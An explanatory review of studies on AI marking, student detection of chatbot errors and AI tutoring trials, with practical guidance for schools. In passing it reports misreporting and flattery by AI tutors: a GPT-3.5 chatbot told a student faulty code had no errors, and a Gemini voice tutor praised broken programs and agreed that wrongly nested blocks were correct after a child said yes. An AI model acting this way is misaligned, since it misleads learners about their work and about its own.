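On the school and textbook questions, the models' average error was between 7% and 11% of the available marks, compared with 5% for the human markers. These results may overstate how well the models would mark real students' work, because older GPT models wrote the answers to all the school, textbook and exam questions. Real students make different mistakes and may use methods from their own course.

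The essay result depends as much on the human markers as on the models. Five experienced people marked each script, a set of five short essays, and the average correlation between two markers was only 0.05. Without a reliable human ranking for comparison, no model could have shown that it ranked the essays well.

The essays also show that a low average error can mislead. When the researchers gave the models example scripts with marks, the error in the models' combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2, but the models still didn't rank the scripts as people did. They had learned roughly where marks usually fall. Giving every script a 66, the human average, would probably have produced an error at least as low.

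Giving a model the correct solution helps it catch wrong answers, but can also make it reject right ones. Without the solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had marked as completely wrong. With the solution, that number fell to 2, but the number of fully correct answers to which all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. In one such case, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the textbook's answer was 9.4. They also rejected sound explanations that were worded in unexpected ways. These numbers are small out of 1,151 answers, but they count only the cases where all five models made the same mistake.

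The models also followed an answer key that was wrong. When the researchers planted errors in the solutions, the combined mark was off by an average of 32% of the available marks, compared with 13% when the models had no solution. One mistake in a teacher's answer key could therefore lower the mark of every student who got that question right.

In mathematics, how accurately a model marks depends heavily on whether it can read the student's work. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on photographs of work from two university courses. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the instructors on 95% of rubric items. Misread handwriting caused 87% of its errors, and it wrongly gave credit about 2.5 times as often as it wrongly withheld it. When a photograph was blurred or rotated, it sometimes invented a correct answer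 that the student hadn't written.

At 95% accuracy per item, about three in ten scripts marked on a seven-item rubric would have at least one wrong decision if the errors were independent. Levine and colleagues consider this accuracy good enough for practice problems, where students get immediate feedback, but not for important exams.

The instructions a model is given also affect how it marks partly correct work. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and M. G. (2026) found that models sometimes took off too many marks and missed valid partial reasoning. Telling the models to give partial credit more generously reduced the average error per question for every model family tested, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

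Models can also mark short written answers well. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* reports trials in 2023 and 2024 in which models' marks were very close to instructors' on average. But an average can hide large errors for individual students, because marks that are too high cancel out marks that are too low.

### Does a human check catch the errors?

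Yeadon and colleagues note that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, says using AI as the only marker would break its current rules. The usual safeguard is for a teacher to review the model's marks, which works only if the teacher corrects the wrong ones.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 teachers in Greece would catch a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a human colleague or an AI system.

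Some teachers saw work with four of its five parts correct, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. The others saw work with only one part correct, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks. The researchers called the distance between a teacher's mark and the fair mark the grading fairness gap.

| Error in the suggested mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label |
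|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. The adjusted difference is 0.3 marks out of 10 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5), which is small for one student on one exercise but would matter more if it affected a student's work repeatedly.

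When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no reliable difference. The interval runs from 0.63 marks closer to the fair mark with the label to 0.41 marks further away, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

The suggested mark mattered more than the label saying who had supposedly given it. Even with a list of the right and wrong parts, the teachers gave marks that were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair one. They corrected generous marks less fully than harsh ones, whichever label the marks carried.

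The AI label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, widening the gap in these groups by 0.44 to 0.53 marks. It had little or no measurable effect on older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, or those less confident with technology. But Goulas and colleagues warn that some differences between groups are uncertain, so this evidence doesn't justify choosing a school's reviewers by age or subject.

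In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains why teachers might defer to a strict machine: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The study's evidence for this explanation is weak. The teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when its mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so the ratings may partly reflect that choice.

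### What the experiment can't show

The experiment was a vignette study, in which teachers responded to a short invented situation. No AI system marked anything, and no real student's grade was at stake. Each teacher made a single decision, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes. The results can't show how often teachers miss a model's errors in a set of real essays, or whether they become more careful after seeing a system fail.

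Teachers might catch more or fewer errors in real marking than in this experiment. A teacher who knows the student may notice that a mark looks wrong. But teachers marking real work have little time and no list of the correct parts. A model also usually gives reasons for its mark, which this experiment left out, and plausible reasons might make a wrong mark harder to reject. The teachers in the sample were all Greek, and were older and more highly qualified than Greek teachers as a whole.

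If the result carries over, it is bad for the strongest students. The models in the Cambridge-led study marked First-class essays about 12 points too low, and the Greek teachers corrected that kind of error less fully when they thought it came from an AI.

One way to avoid this is for the teacher to mark first, without seeing the model's mark. OpRaise suggests that a model and a person could mark independently, with a review if their marks differ widely. The Greek experiment didn't test this arrangement, which could create a lot of work. In the Cambridge-led study, reviewing every assignment where the combined mark was more than three points from the human mark would have meant reviewing 49% of assignments at Cambridge, 59% at Nottingham and 75% at Manchester Metropolitan. A higher threshold would flag fewer assignments, but many of those flagged would be very good or very weak essays, for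 which the model's mark is least reliable.

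## Do students notice when the model is wrong?

The Greek teachers knew their subject and had a list of the right and wrong parts, but they only partly corrected a wrong mark. Students reading a model's explanation rarely have a list like that, and they often turn to the model because they don't know the subject yet.

### Why a wrong explanation is hard to spot

Checking an answer takes much of the knowledge the student was asking for. A small study, *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), looked at how 20 physics students judged a model's solution to a complex problem. Seventeen used GPT-5.4 mini and three used Gemini 3 Flash. Students who had solved at least part of the problem themselves examined the physics and mathematics of the response. The 12 who hadn't reached a consistent result had trouble following the mathematics and were especially likely to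 worry about skipped steps, but that worry didn't mean they had found an error. One student was cautious, but "not because I think it is wrong".

Readers who can't check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, explains that people apply the habits of human conversation to computers, so they take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence. A model can show all three and still give a wrong answer. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) describes earlier research in which middle school students found an inaccurate answer convincing because it was clearly organised. In another case, children trusted a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical.

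Herklotz and colleagues suggest that students may also not expect errors in something their teacher has given them, such as the feedback on the Munich statistics exam. But the researchers think an error that a student confidently notices could help, because the student goes over the material again.

*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) points out that confusion makes errors harder to spot. A confused student can't easily tell whether the explanation is wrong or they have misunderstood it, and may even doubt the exercise. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a chatbot running on the now outdated GPT-3.5 repeatedly failed to fix faulty code, then told the student that the code had no errors.

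### An experiment with planted errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well learners catch errors when they have the means and a reason to check. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the material. They put it in an online learning environment similar to Coursera and recruited 177 college students and adult learners.

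Participants worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they liked. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

Learners had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no planted errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. Undetected errors also harmed learners' belief in their own ability to succeed.

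Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This can work for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may have no relevant knowledge or the wrong idea. For example, a student who thinks "median" is another word for "mean" won't notice when a reply confuses the two. Other learners, especially those new to the topic, assumed the chatbot knew better than they did and didn't check. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Li, Song and colleagues have since tested chatbots that express uncertainty in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026).

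The study was quasi-experimental, without fully randomised groups, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap in practice scores. However, a gap of at least 30 points is probably too large to come from those differences alone. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low practice scores suggest that many learners missed the errors.

Because the researchers planted the errors, the results don't show how often a real model would make them. A current model should make far fewer in introductory statistics. The practice scores measure only the immediate harm, not what people remembered later. The comparison group had an error-free chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes is worse than no chatbot.

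### Fewer reports and bigger losses

Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Two other groups, women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics, had larger drops in their practice scores when they met errors.

Reporting errors and solving the problem correctly are separate outcomes. One learner might report nothing but still solve the problem with the textbook, while another might report as many errors as everyone else but lose more marks whenever they miss one. The results therefore don't show that women were worse at spotting errors.

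Models tend to give slightly weaker replies to non-native English, so non-native speakers may encounter more errors, and they may also report fewer of them.

### When the model makes its own mistakes

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed what students did with a model's real errors. They taught 318 university students a short course in a subject the students hadn't studied. Of these, 237 learned game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people choose, and 81 learned the programming language Python. Two-thirds of the students could use GPT-4o for the lesson, assignment and review, but nobody could use it in the final exam.

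In Python, GPT-4o got nearly everything right. In game theory, its accuracy depended on the difficulty of the problem, and so did students' ability to judge its answers:

| Game theory problems | GPT-4o's accuracy | How often students corrected its wrong answers | How often students didn't adopt its right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | High | Most often | Least often |
| Medium | Much lower | Much less often | More often |
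| Hard | Partly recovered | Much less often | More often |

Students were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the problems where GPT-4o made more mistakes. Even on easy problems, most of their corrections matched a correct answer that GPT-4o gave later. Students corrected fewer errors on their own, and almost none on the hard problems. One student replaced a right answer with a wrong one that GPT-4o suggested. Students who passed over a right answer mostly did so because of their own reasoning, not because GPT-4o had also given them a conflicting wrong one.

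Many students asked for the answer without first attempting the problem. In game theory, the share who did this rose from about a third on the first problem to more than 80% on the last. The study's design probably encouraged this, because students had only 20 minutes for the assignment and could earn a bonus based partly on speed.

Students had a rough idea of how reliable the model was. Those learning Python rated its accuracy higher than those learning game theory. But after the session, students with access to GPT-4o had become less worried about inaccurate answers than students without it.

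The researchers also gave the assignment questions to newer models, which were clearly more accurate on the medium and hard game theory problems but still made some errors. A student using a current model would have fewer mistakes to catch, but might not catch a larger share of them.

### What explains who catches an error?

Yi and colleagues grouped the students who had access to GPT-4o by how they mainly used it. Of the 158 in game theory, 33 never used it for the assignment, 47 mostly copied its answers, and 47 usually tried the problem first. Only seven checked or questioned its replies, and 24 corrected its errors. Students in the last three groups tended to do better in the exam than those who copied its answers or didn't use it.

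Students who started with stronger mathematics were more likely to be in those three groups. The researchers divided prior knowledge into three levels, and each step up raised the likelihood by about 16 percentage points. A similar step up in university ranking raised it by 17 points.

These habits explain only part of why better-prepared students did better in the exam, though the paper's title suggests a fuller explanation. In game theory, they accounted for 14% of the link between university ranking and exam scores, and 19% of the link between prior knowledge and scores. In Python, they accounted for just over 30% of each link, but those figures are based on only 54 students.

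The researchers also did not assign students to these habits. Students who correct a wrong answer may do well in the exam because they already understood the topic, so the study can't show that teaching a weaker student to question the model would raise their score by the same amount. A separate study, *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026), found no significant difference in exam scores when 220 algorithms students judged often-flawed ChatGPT solutions instead of solving the hardest homework problems.

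### Students who know to look for errors

Students do much better when they have studied the subject and are asked to judge an answer. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to multiple-choice physics questions, each with a short explanation. Two of the solutions were wrong.

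| GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions, but they also rejected 21.1% of the right ones. (One sentence in the results section says that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.)

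This is far better than the 15% in the planted-error experiment, but the tasks were very different. The engineering students had taken or were taking a relevant course, and they were asked directly whether each solution was correct. Students doing homework aren't asked this. This result shows that students can catch this kind of error when they look for it, but it doesn't show that they usually look for it.

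It is unclear whether experience with AI helps students notice errors. Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements, which they interpret as poorer error detection. But their measure counts all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions, so heavy users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. In Li's experiment, by contrast, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors.

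Students can also lose marks by rejecting good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during a quiz. In 46 of them (15%), the student ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong, which was more common than following an incorrect suggestion. In another 66, the student followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong. The study concludes that students did not over-rely on AI, but if ChatGPT rarely gave wrong suggestions, students had few chances to follow one.

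Trust has a similar trade-off. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information, found that participants who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when its first answer was right and less accurate when that answer was wrong.

### Moving towards the model's answer

*Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026) examines how seeing a model's answers changes the answers students give. Master's students on two courses took a multiple-choice test on material they had already covered. One group on each course took the test unaided, then retook it with GPT-4o's answers and explanations, some of which were wrong.

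| Course | GPT-4o's score | Students' score without its answers | Students' score with its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis (11 students) | 90% | 81% | 85% |
| Computer vision (9 students) | 84% | 95% | 94% |

In both courses, students' answers became more like GPT-4o's. In visual data analysis, where GPT-4o had done better than the students, seven of the 11 improved and two got worse. In computer vision, where the students had done better than GPT-4o, nobody improved and two of the nine got worse.

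This pattern suggests that students moved towards the model's answers without reliably telling the right ones from the wrong ones. But the groups were very small, and the drop in computer vision was only a third of a point out of 32. The researchers' main statistical test showed no significant effect in either course, so a larger study is needed to test whether the model harms students who already outperform it.

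### What do schoolchildren notice?

The evidence on schoolchildren is limited. It comes mostly from small studies of what children believed or how they behaved, and does not reliably show what share of errors children catch.

*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) studied 23 children aged 9 to 13 at a German school. The children were learning Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks. One task was to make a cat walk in a square. A voice tutor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash could see their screens and talk to them.

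The tutor missed the error in 371 (62%) of the 603 replies it gave when there was one to discuss. In an earlier test, where an adult described the errors, it had missed 16%. All 23 children had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong. After about 45 minutes with it, nine still trusted its answers to always be correct. Only seven had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense, although it had missed errors in every session but one.

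The tutor gave incorrect instructions in 231 replies, but children corrected it in 54 of their 1,216 spoken messages, and some of these corrections were about its tone or speed. One child complained to someone else that the tutor "says that is great" when the program didn't run properly.

The 62% figure counts replies, so one unresolved error could count several times. An error the tutor misses is especially hard for a child to notice, because the tutor moves on. The child may see the cat go the wrong way when the program runs, but might blame their own work. The children's answers could also mislead the tutor. In one conversation, a child said "yes" and the tutor told the child that the blocks were correctly nested, although they weren't.

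Older pupils can also be too trusting. In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), high school students used ChatGPT during physics experiments on sound, and most groups seemed to accept its answers as true. Students who knew little about waves had few ways to challenge them. A group taking a more advanced physics course got useful help finding a formula for the speed of sound that accounted for temperature.

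In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. The software secretly replaced some replies with plausible but wrong ones until a learner had given the chatbot clear enough instructions. Learners therefore saw different numbers of errors, which would make it hard to compare how well different ages caught them. The study's main questions were about design and trust rather than error detection.

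Students aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than students aged 14 to 18 did. Some of the younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers, but still called the chatbots trustworthy because they did what they were built to do. So a child who says they trust a chatbot may not mean that they expect its answers to be true.

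## How should a class use a model that can misread and mislead?

Suppose each of 30 students gets 20 answers from a model over a term, 600 in all. If 7% of the answers contain an error, the class receives 42 wrong answers. If students report 15% of those, about 36 go unreported, a little more than one per student.

This is only an illustration. The 7% comes from an older model's feedback on the Munich statistics exam and the 15% from the separate experiment with planted errors, so a school has to measure both rates itself.

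The calculation does help with one choice, though. The number of unreported errors is

number of answers × error rate × (1 − share reported).

When students report few of the model's errors, lowering its error rate helps more than improving their checking. Halving the error rate cuts the 36 unreported errors to 18, while doubling the share of errors that students report, from 15% to 30%, cuts them only to 29.

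### Shorter replies and expressions of doubt

Li and colleagues followed up their planted-error experiment by testing two changes developers could make to how a chatbot words its replies. Shorter replies made learners better at detecting errors that involved faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. Learners adopted wrong answers less often when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers suggest making the expressions of uncertainty more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot. As in the first experiment, the groups were not fully randomised.

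Constant doubt can make students more cautious, but it can't show them which answers to check. If a warning appears on all 600 answers in the illustration, an answer with a warning still has a 7% chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that the warning appears on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 25 | 56 | 31% |
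| No warning | 17 | 502 | 3% |

A student who checks only the answers with a warning now checks 81 instead of 600, and those 81 include 25 of the 42 errors. These rates are invented, and real confidence scores become less reliable when some questions are ambiguous. A school should therefore ask a supplier how often its warnings appear on wrong answers and how often on right ones.

The wording of a warning matters too. According to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use "likely" for an 80% probability, but people take it to mean 65%. So a model could give students the wrong impression even if its internal confidence is accurate.

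Many products carry a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a notice with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, 2026). The pupils practised algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox, who gave hints. At three points, some pupils saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them only to read his guidance carefully. Maddox's hints were pre-written and contained no errors.

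Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. Their error rates and the time they spent on each step did not differ reliably. The researchers suggest that the warning may have made pupils more reflective, but asking for another hint isn't the same as checking the first one, because the same fox gives both. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the study has no results on learning.

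### Being handed answers and being given wrong ones

A student who copies a model's correct solution misses the practice, and one who believes a wrong solution may learn something false. A more accurate model reduces only the risk of learning something false. It could make students miss more practice by giving them less reason to attempt the work themselves.

The best-known trial of AI in school mathematics mixes the two. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Teachers first reviewed a topic that the class had already studied. Students then practised it without AI, with a standard chat interface running on GPT-4, or with a version designed to protect learning by giving hints. The researchers chose each class's form of practice at random. Afterwards, everyone took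 a test without AI.

| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

According to The Hechinger Report, the standard chatbot solved only half of the problems correctly. Its method was wrong 42% of the time and its arithmetic 8% of the time. These error rates date from autumn 2023 and have little bearing on current models.

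Unlike the standard chatbot, the hint-giving tutor withheld answers, but it also made far fewer mistakes because the researchers had given it the correct solutions. The trial therefore can't show how much of the 17% drop came from students being given answers and how much came from wrong methods. The researchers think being given answers mattered more, because students often simply asked for them.

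In surveys, students who used the standard chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to get either no feedback on 12 mathematics problems or model-written feedback that was wrong none, half or all of the time. Learners whose feedback was always accurate improved more than those who got none. Surprisingly, so did learners whose feedback was always wrong, although they were more confused and took longer. The researchers think these learners spotted the errors and had to work harder to make sense of the problem. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time made no statistically significant gain.

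This doesn't make wrong feedback safe. Learners soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time, but they come to trust one that is wrong in only 7% of its answers. Learners who knew more mathematics were better at recognising that the feedback was inaccurate. The tests before and after the lesson used identical questions, so the gains may not carry over to new problems.

If students lose practice by getting answers from a model, better models alone won't fix the problem. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no reliable difference in learning between studies that used different model versions, even though GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that the tasks rarely needed the newer model's extra ability. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that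 students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

### Do students ask for help when they make a mistake?

A tutor that withholds answers can help only if students talk to it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, students in the daily remedial mathematics sessions practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available. In the other grades, the sessions continued as usual, often with other practice software.

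Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per school year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. The effect was close to zero in the first year and larger in the second, when students practised more, but the difference between the years could be due to chance.

The gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The trial compared whole programmes, so it can't isolate Khanmigo's contribution, but usage records from the second year suggest that the contribution was small. Although 96% of students tried it, the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically beside each exercise, but students messaged it about as often as before.

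The messages themselves gave the tutor little to work with:

| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering the tutor's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A question about the mathematics or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the task | 9.3% |

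Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. An answer of just "60" doesn't show how the student got it, so tests in which every student explains their answer probably overstate how good a model's diagnoses would be in an ordinary lesson.

Students have also made little use of an AI tutoring programme other than Khanmigo, according to a Stanford study described by LA School Report. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, while the schools had expected two 30-minute sessions.

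### Making students try again

A tutor can step in after every mistake instead of waiting for a student to ask. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested this with 400 American adults who had failed to write a simple equation about a fence. Everyone attempted three similar problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, another also read a standard explanation, and a third also read an explanation of their own mistake. The fourth group talked with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked questions to guide them to the answer.

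In one problem, a play yard uses 500 feet of fencing, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. A participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500, which leaves out a whole side. When asked about the full perimeter, the participant explained, "we don't need that side so I removed one x." The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet, and the participant corrected the equation to 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

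The tutor guided people to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On harder versions of the three problems, the tutored group scored nine percentage points higher than the two groups that read explanations. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). The tutored group did no better than the others on two questions that went beyond what people had practised.

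People who talked with the tutor spent 13.3 minutes on the three problems, while the other groups spent about seven. No comparison group spent an extra six minutes on more problems, so the benefit may have come partly from longer practice. People took the test immediately afterward, and the study didn't measure how much they remembered later.

Explaining a person's own mistake did not work reliably better than giving the standard explanation, and neither clearly worked better than showing the correct equation, although people rated the explanations more helpful. This gives schools choosing software a reason to care less about how personal the explanations are and more about whether students have to correct their work.

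The evidence from schoolchildren is weaker. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomised more than 6,000 middle school students in the same Tennessee district to practise with or without AI support. The support made students more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake, but they completed fewer questions. On a test a week later, the most promising result came from combining AI support with requiring students to show mastery before moving on, but the gain was only marginally significant and mostly limited to material they had practised.

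### Teaching students how to ask

Teachers can guide how students use a model even if they can't change the software. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) compared three groups on a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. One practised without a model, one used GPT-4o mini freely, and one used it after training. The training presented the model as a fallible tutor and taught students to ask it for reasoning and hints, test themselves and check its answers. Nobody could use the model in quizzes or the final exam.

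| | No model | Free use | Guided use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last practice assignment | 52% | 66% | 52% |
| Last quiz, without help | 50% | 57% | 73% |
| Final exam, without help | 56% | 56% | 70% |

The free-use group scored highest on the last practice assignment, but the guided group scored highest on the quiz and exam. So marks for assisted homework can mislead a teacher about who has learned the material.

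The results are promising but tentative. The researchers divided students into balanced groups by hand, not at random, and analysed only 37 of the 50. They also moved four students between the two groups that had a model, based on how those students had actually used it, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of student who follows advice. The differences in exam scores could be due to chance.

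Getting students to ask for explanations seems easier than getting them to doubt the explanations they receive. After the training, guided students nearly always asked for reasoning instead of just an answer, but they followed the advice about checking replies only 41% of the time. The rate for free users was 30%, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Choices for a teacher

These trials support some classroom choices directly. Others rest on what is known about models' errors, and nobody in these studies compared the alternatives.

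| Choice | Sensible starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or hints | Hints, with no full solution before an attempt | Tested: Bastani and colleagues found less harm with a tutor that gave hints and had the solutions |
| Follow-up questions | Have the student correct each mistake | Tested: small immediate gain in adults, weaker evidence in children |
| Reference answers | Supply them, after checking them | Partly tested: part of successful tutoring designs, but rarely varied alone |
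| Before or after first teaching | After | Reasoned |
| Low or high stakes | Practice and drafts, not final marks | Reasoned from tests of marking |
| Age | Closer supervision for younger children | Reasoned |
| Lessons that show models failing | Use examples from the class's own subject | Reasoned |

Students need some knowledge of a topic to recognise a wrong explanation, which is a reason to wait until the teacher has introduced it before using the model. But waiting is not enough, because all the students in the Turkish trial had already studied the topic, and those with the standard chatbot still did worse on the test. Teachers should therefore also ask students for an attempt on paper before anyone opens the chat. Students can then compare their attempt with the reply, and including it in their message gives the model more context.

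A model's mistake on practice work may do little harm if the class goes over the work the next day. A wrong final mark is harder to correct, and the Greek teachers' partial corrections suggest that a quick human check isn't enough to make a model safe for grading.

Giving a model the correct solution reduces one source of error, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models with the solution still struggled to locate the first wrong step in a student's working. Giving a model course materials can help students produce better work without clearly improving what they remember. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students who prepared with a chatbot tailored to their course scored higher on their written preparation and in group discussion. On a later memory test, they averaged 1.7 out of 2, compared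 with 1.5 without the chatbot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

There is little direct evidence that younger pupils are less likely to question a chatbot. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* argues that they are, because primary pupils are still learning to monitor their own thinking. Consistent with this, the German children kept trusting a voice tutor that missed their errors, but that study had no older group for comparison. With young children, a teacher could put questions to the model on a shared screen and have the class discuss each reply, so that everyone sees the same mistakes and the teacher can point them out.

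### Lessons that show models failing

Some schools now teach students about these errors. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a training session for teachers in Charleston, South Carolina, where the instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The tool labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". The district's course for students covers less obvious errors, such as a chatbot inventing studies for a research paper, and advises students to verify any factual information they use in classwork.

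The map is a memorable warning, but it could lead students to expect mistakes to look ridiculous, and so to trust a well-written paragraph even more. The errors that do the most harm in homework are fluent and plausible, unlike "Sopth", which anyone can see isn't a country. Gecker and Bynum don't report whether the lessons change what students do later.

A lesson could instead use four replies to questions from the current topic, all written in the same confident tone. One might contain a factual error, and another might misinterpret the question, for example by accurately describing Thomas Cromwell when a class studying the Civil War meant Oliver. The other two should be correct. Students decide which replies to trust, find evidence in their notes or textbook, and rewrite the unclear question so it has only one reading.

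The correct replies matter because a class that sees only failures may learn to reject everything. In Deutsch and Oca's study, engineering students who were good at catching wrong solutions also rejected about a fifth of the right ones. A teacher can count how many wrong replies students accept and how many right ones they reject, then repeat the exercise a month later with new replies. This would show only how students check replies when a teacher tells them to, not whether they do it at home.

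### How a school can run its own trial

Published error rates rarely match a school's subjects, students or software. Two teachers can produce a more relevant figure from questions that their own students have asked:

1. Collect about 100 questions at random from students' chats or notebooks, with permission and without names. Keep the original spelling and grammar.
2. Add a separate set of harder cases, including ambiguous questions, questions with a false belief built in, and messages from students who are learning English or write in a dialect.
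3. Ask the students what they meant, while they still remember, and write down what a good reply would contain. For an ambiguous question, a good reply might ask for clarification or state which reading it assumes.
4. Write a second version of each non-native or dialectal message in standard English, and check with the student that the meaning is the same.
5. Enter every version several times in the product that students will use, starting a new chat each time.
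6. Have both teachers score the replies separately, without knowing which version each reply answers.

Teachers should record misreadings and false statements separately, since they need different remedies. They should also count the model's needless clarifying questions and its corrections of things the student had right. Otherwise, a model that questions everything would look like the safest choice.

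The random set gives the overall error rate, and the harder set shows where the model fails. Mixing the two would make the model look worse than it is in everyday use. Even 100 questions give only a rough estimate. If the model gets seven wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. If it gets none wrong, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Running each question three times shows how stable the replies are, but the sample is still only 100 questions.

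The informative pairs are those in which the model answers one version well and the other badly. Suppose it fails only the student's wording in eight pairs and only the standard wording in one. That split would be unlikely if wording made no difference (*p* = 0.04), and the school would have good reason to look for another product or give students who write that way more help.

A teacher can estimate how many errors students catch by giving them ten of the model's replies, three of them wrong, and asking which ones they would rely on. The class should go over the answers right afterwards so that nobody leaves believing a false one. Students will probably catch more errors in this exercise than they would during homework.

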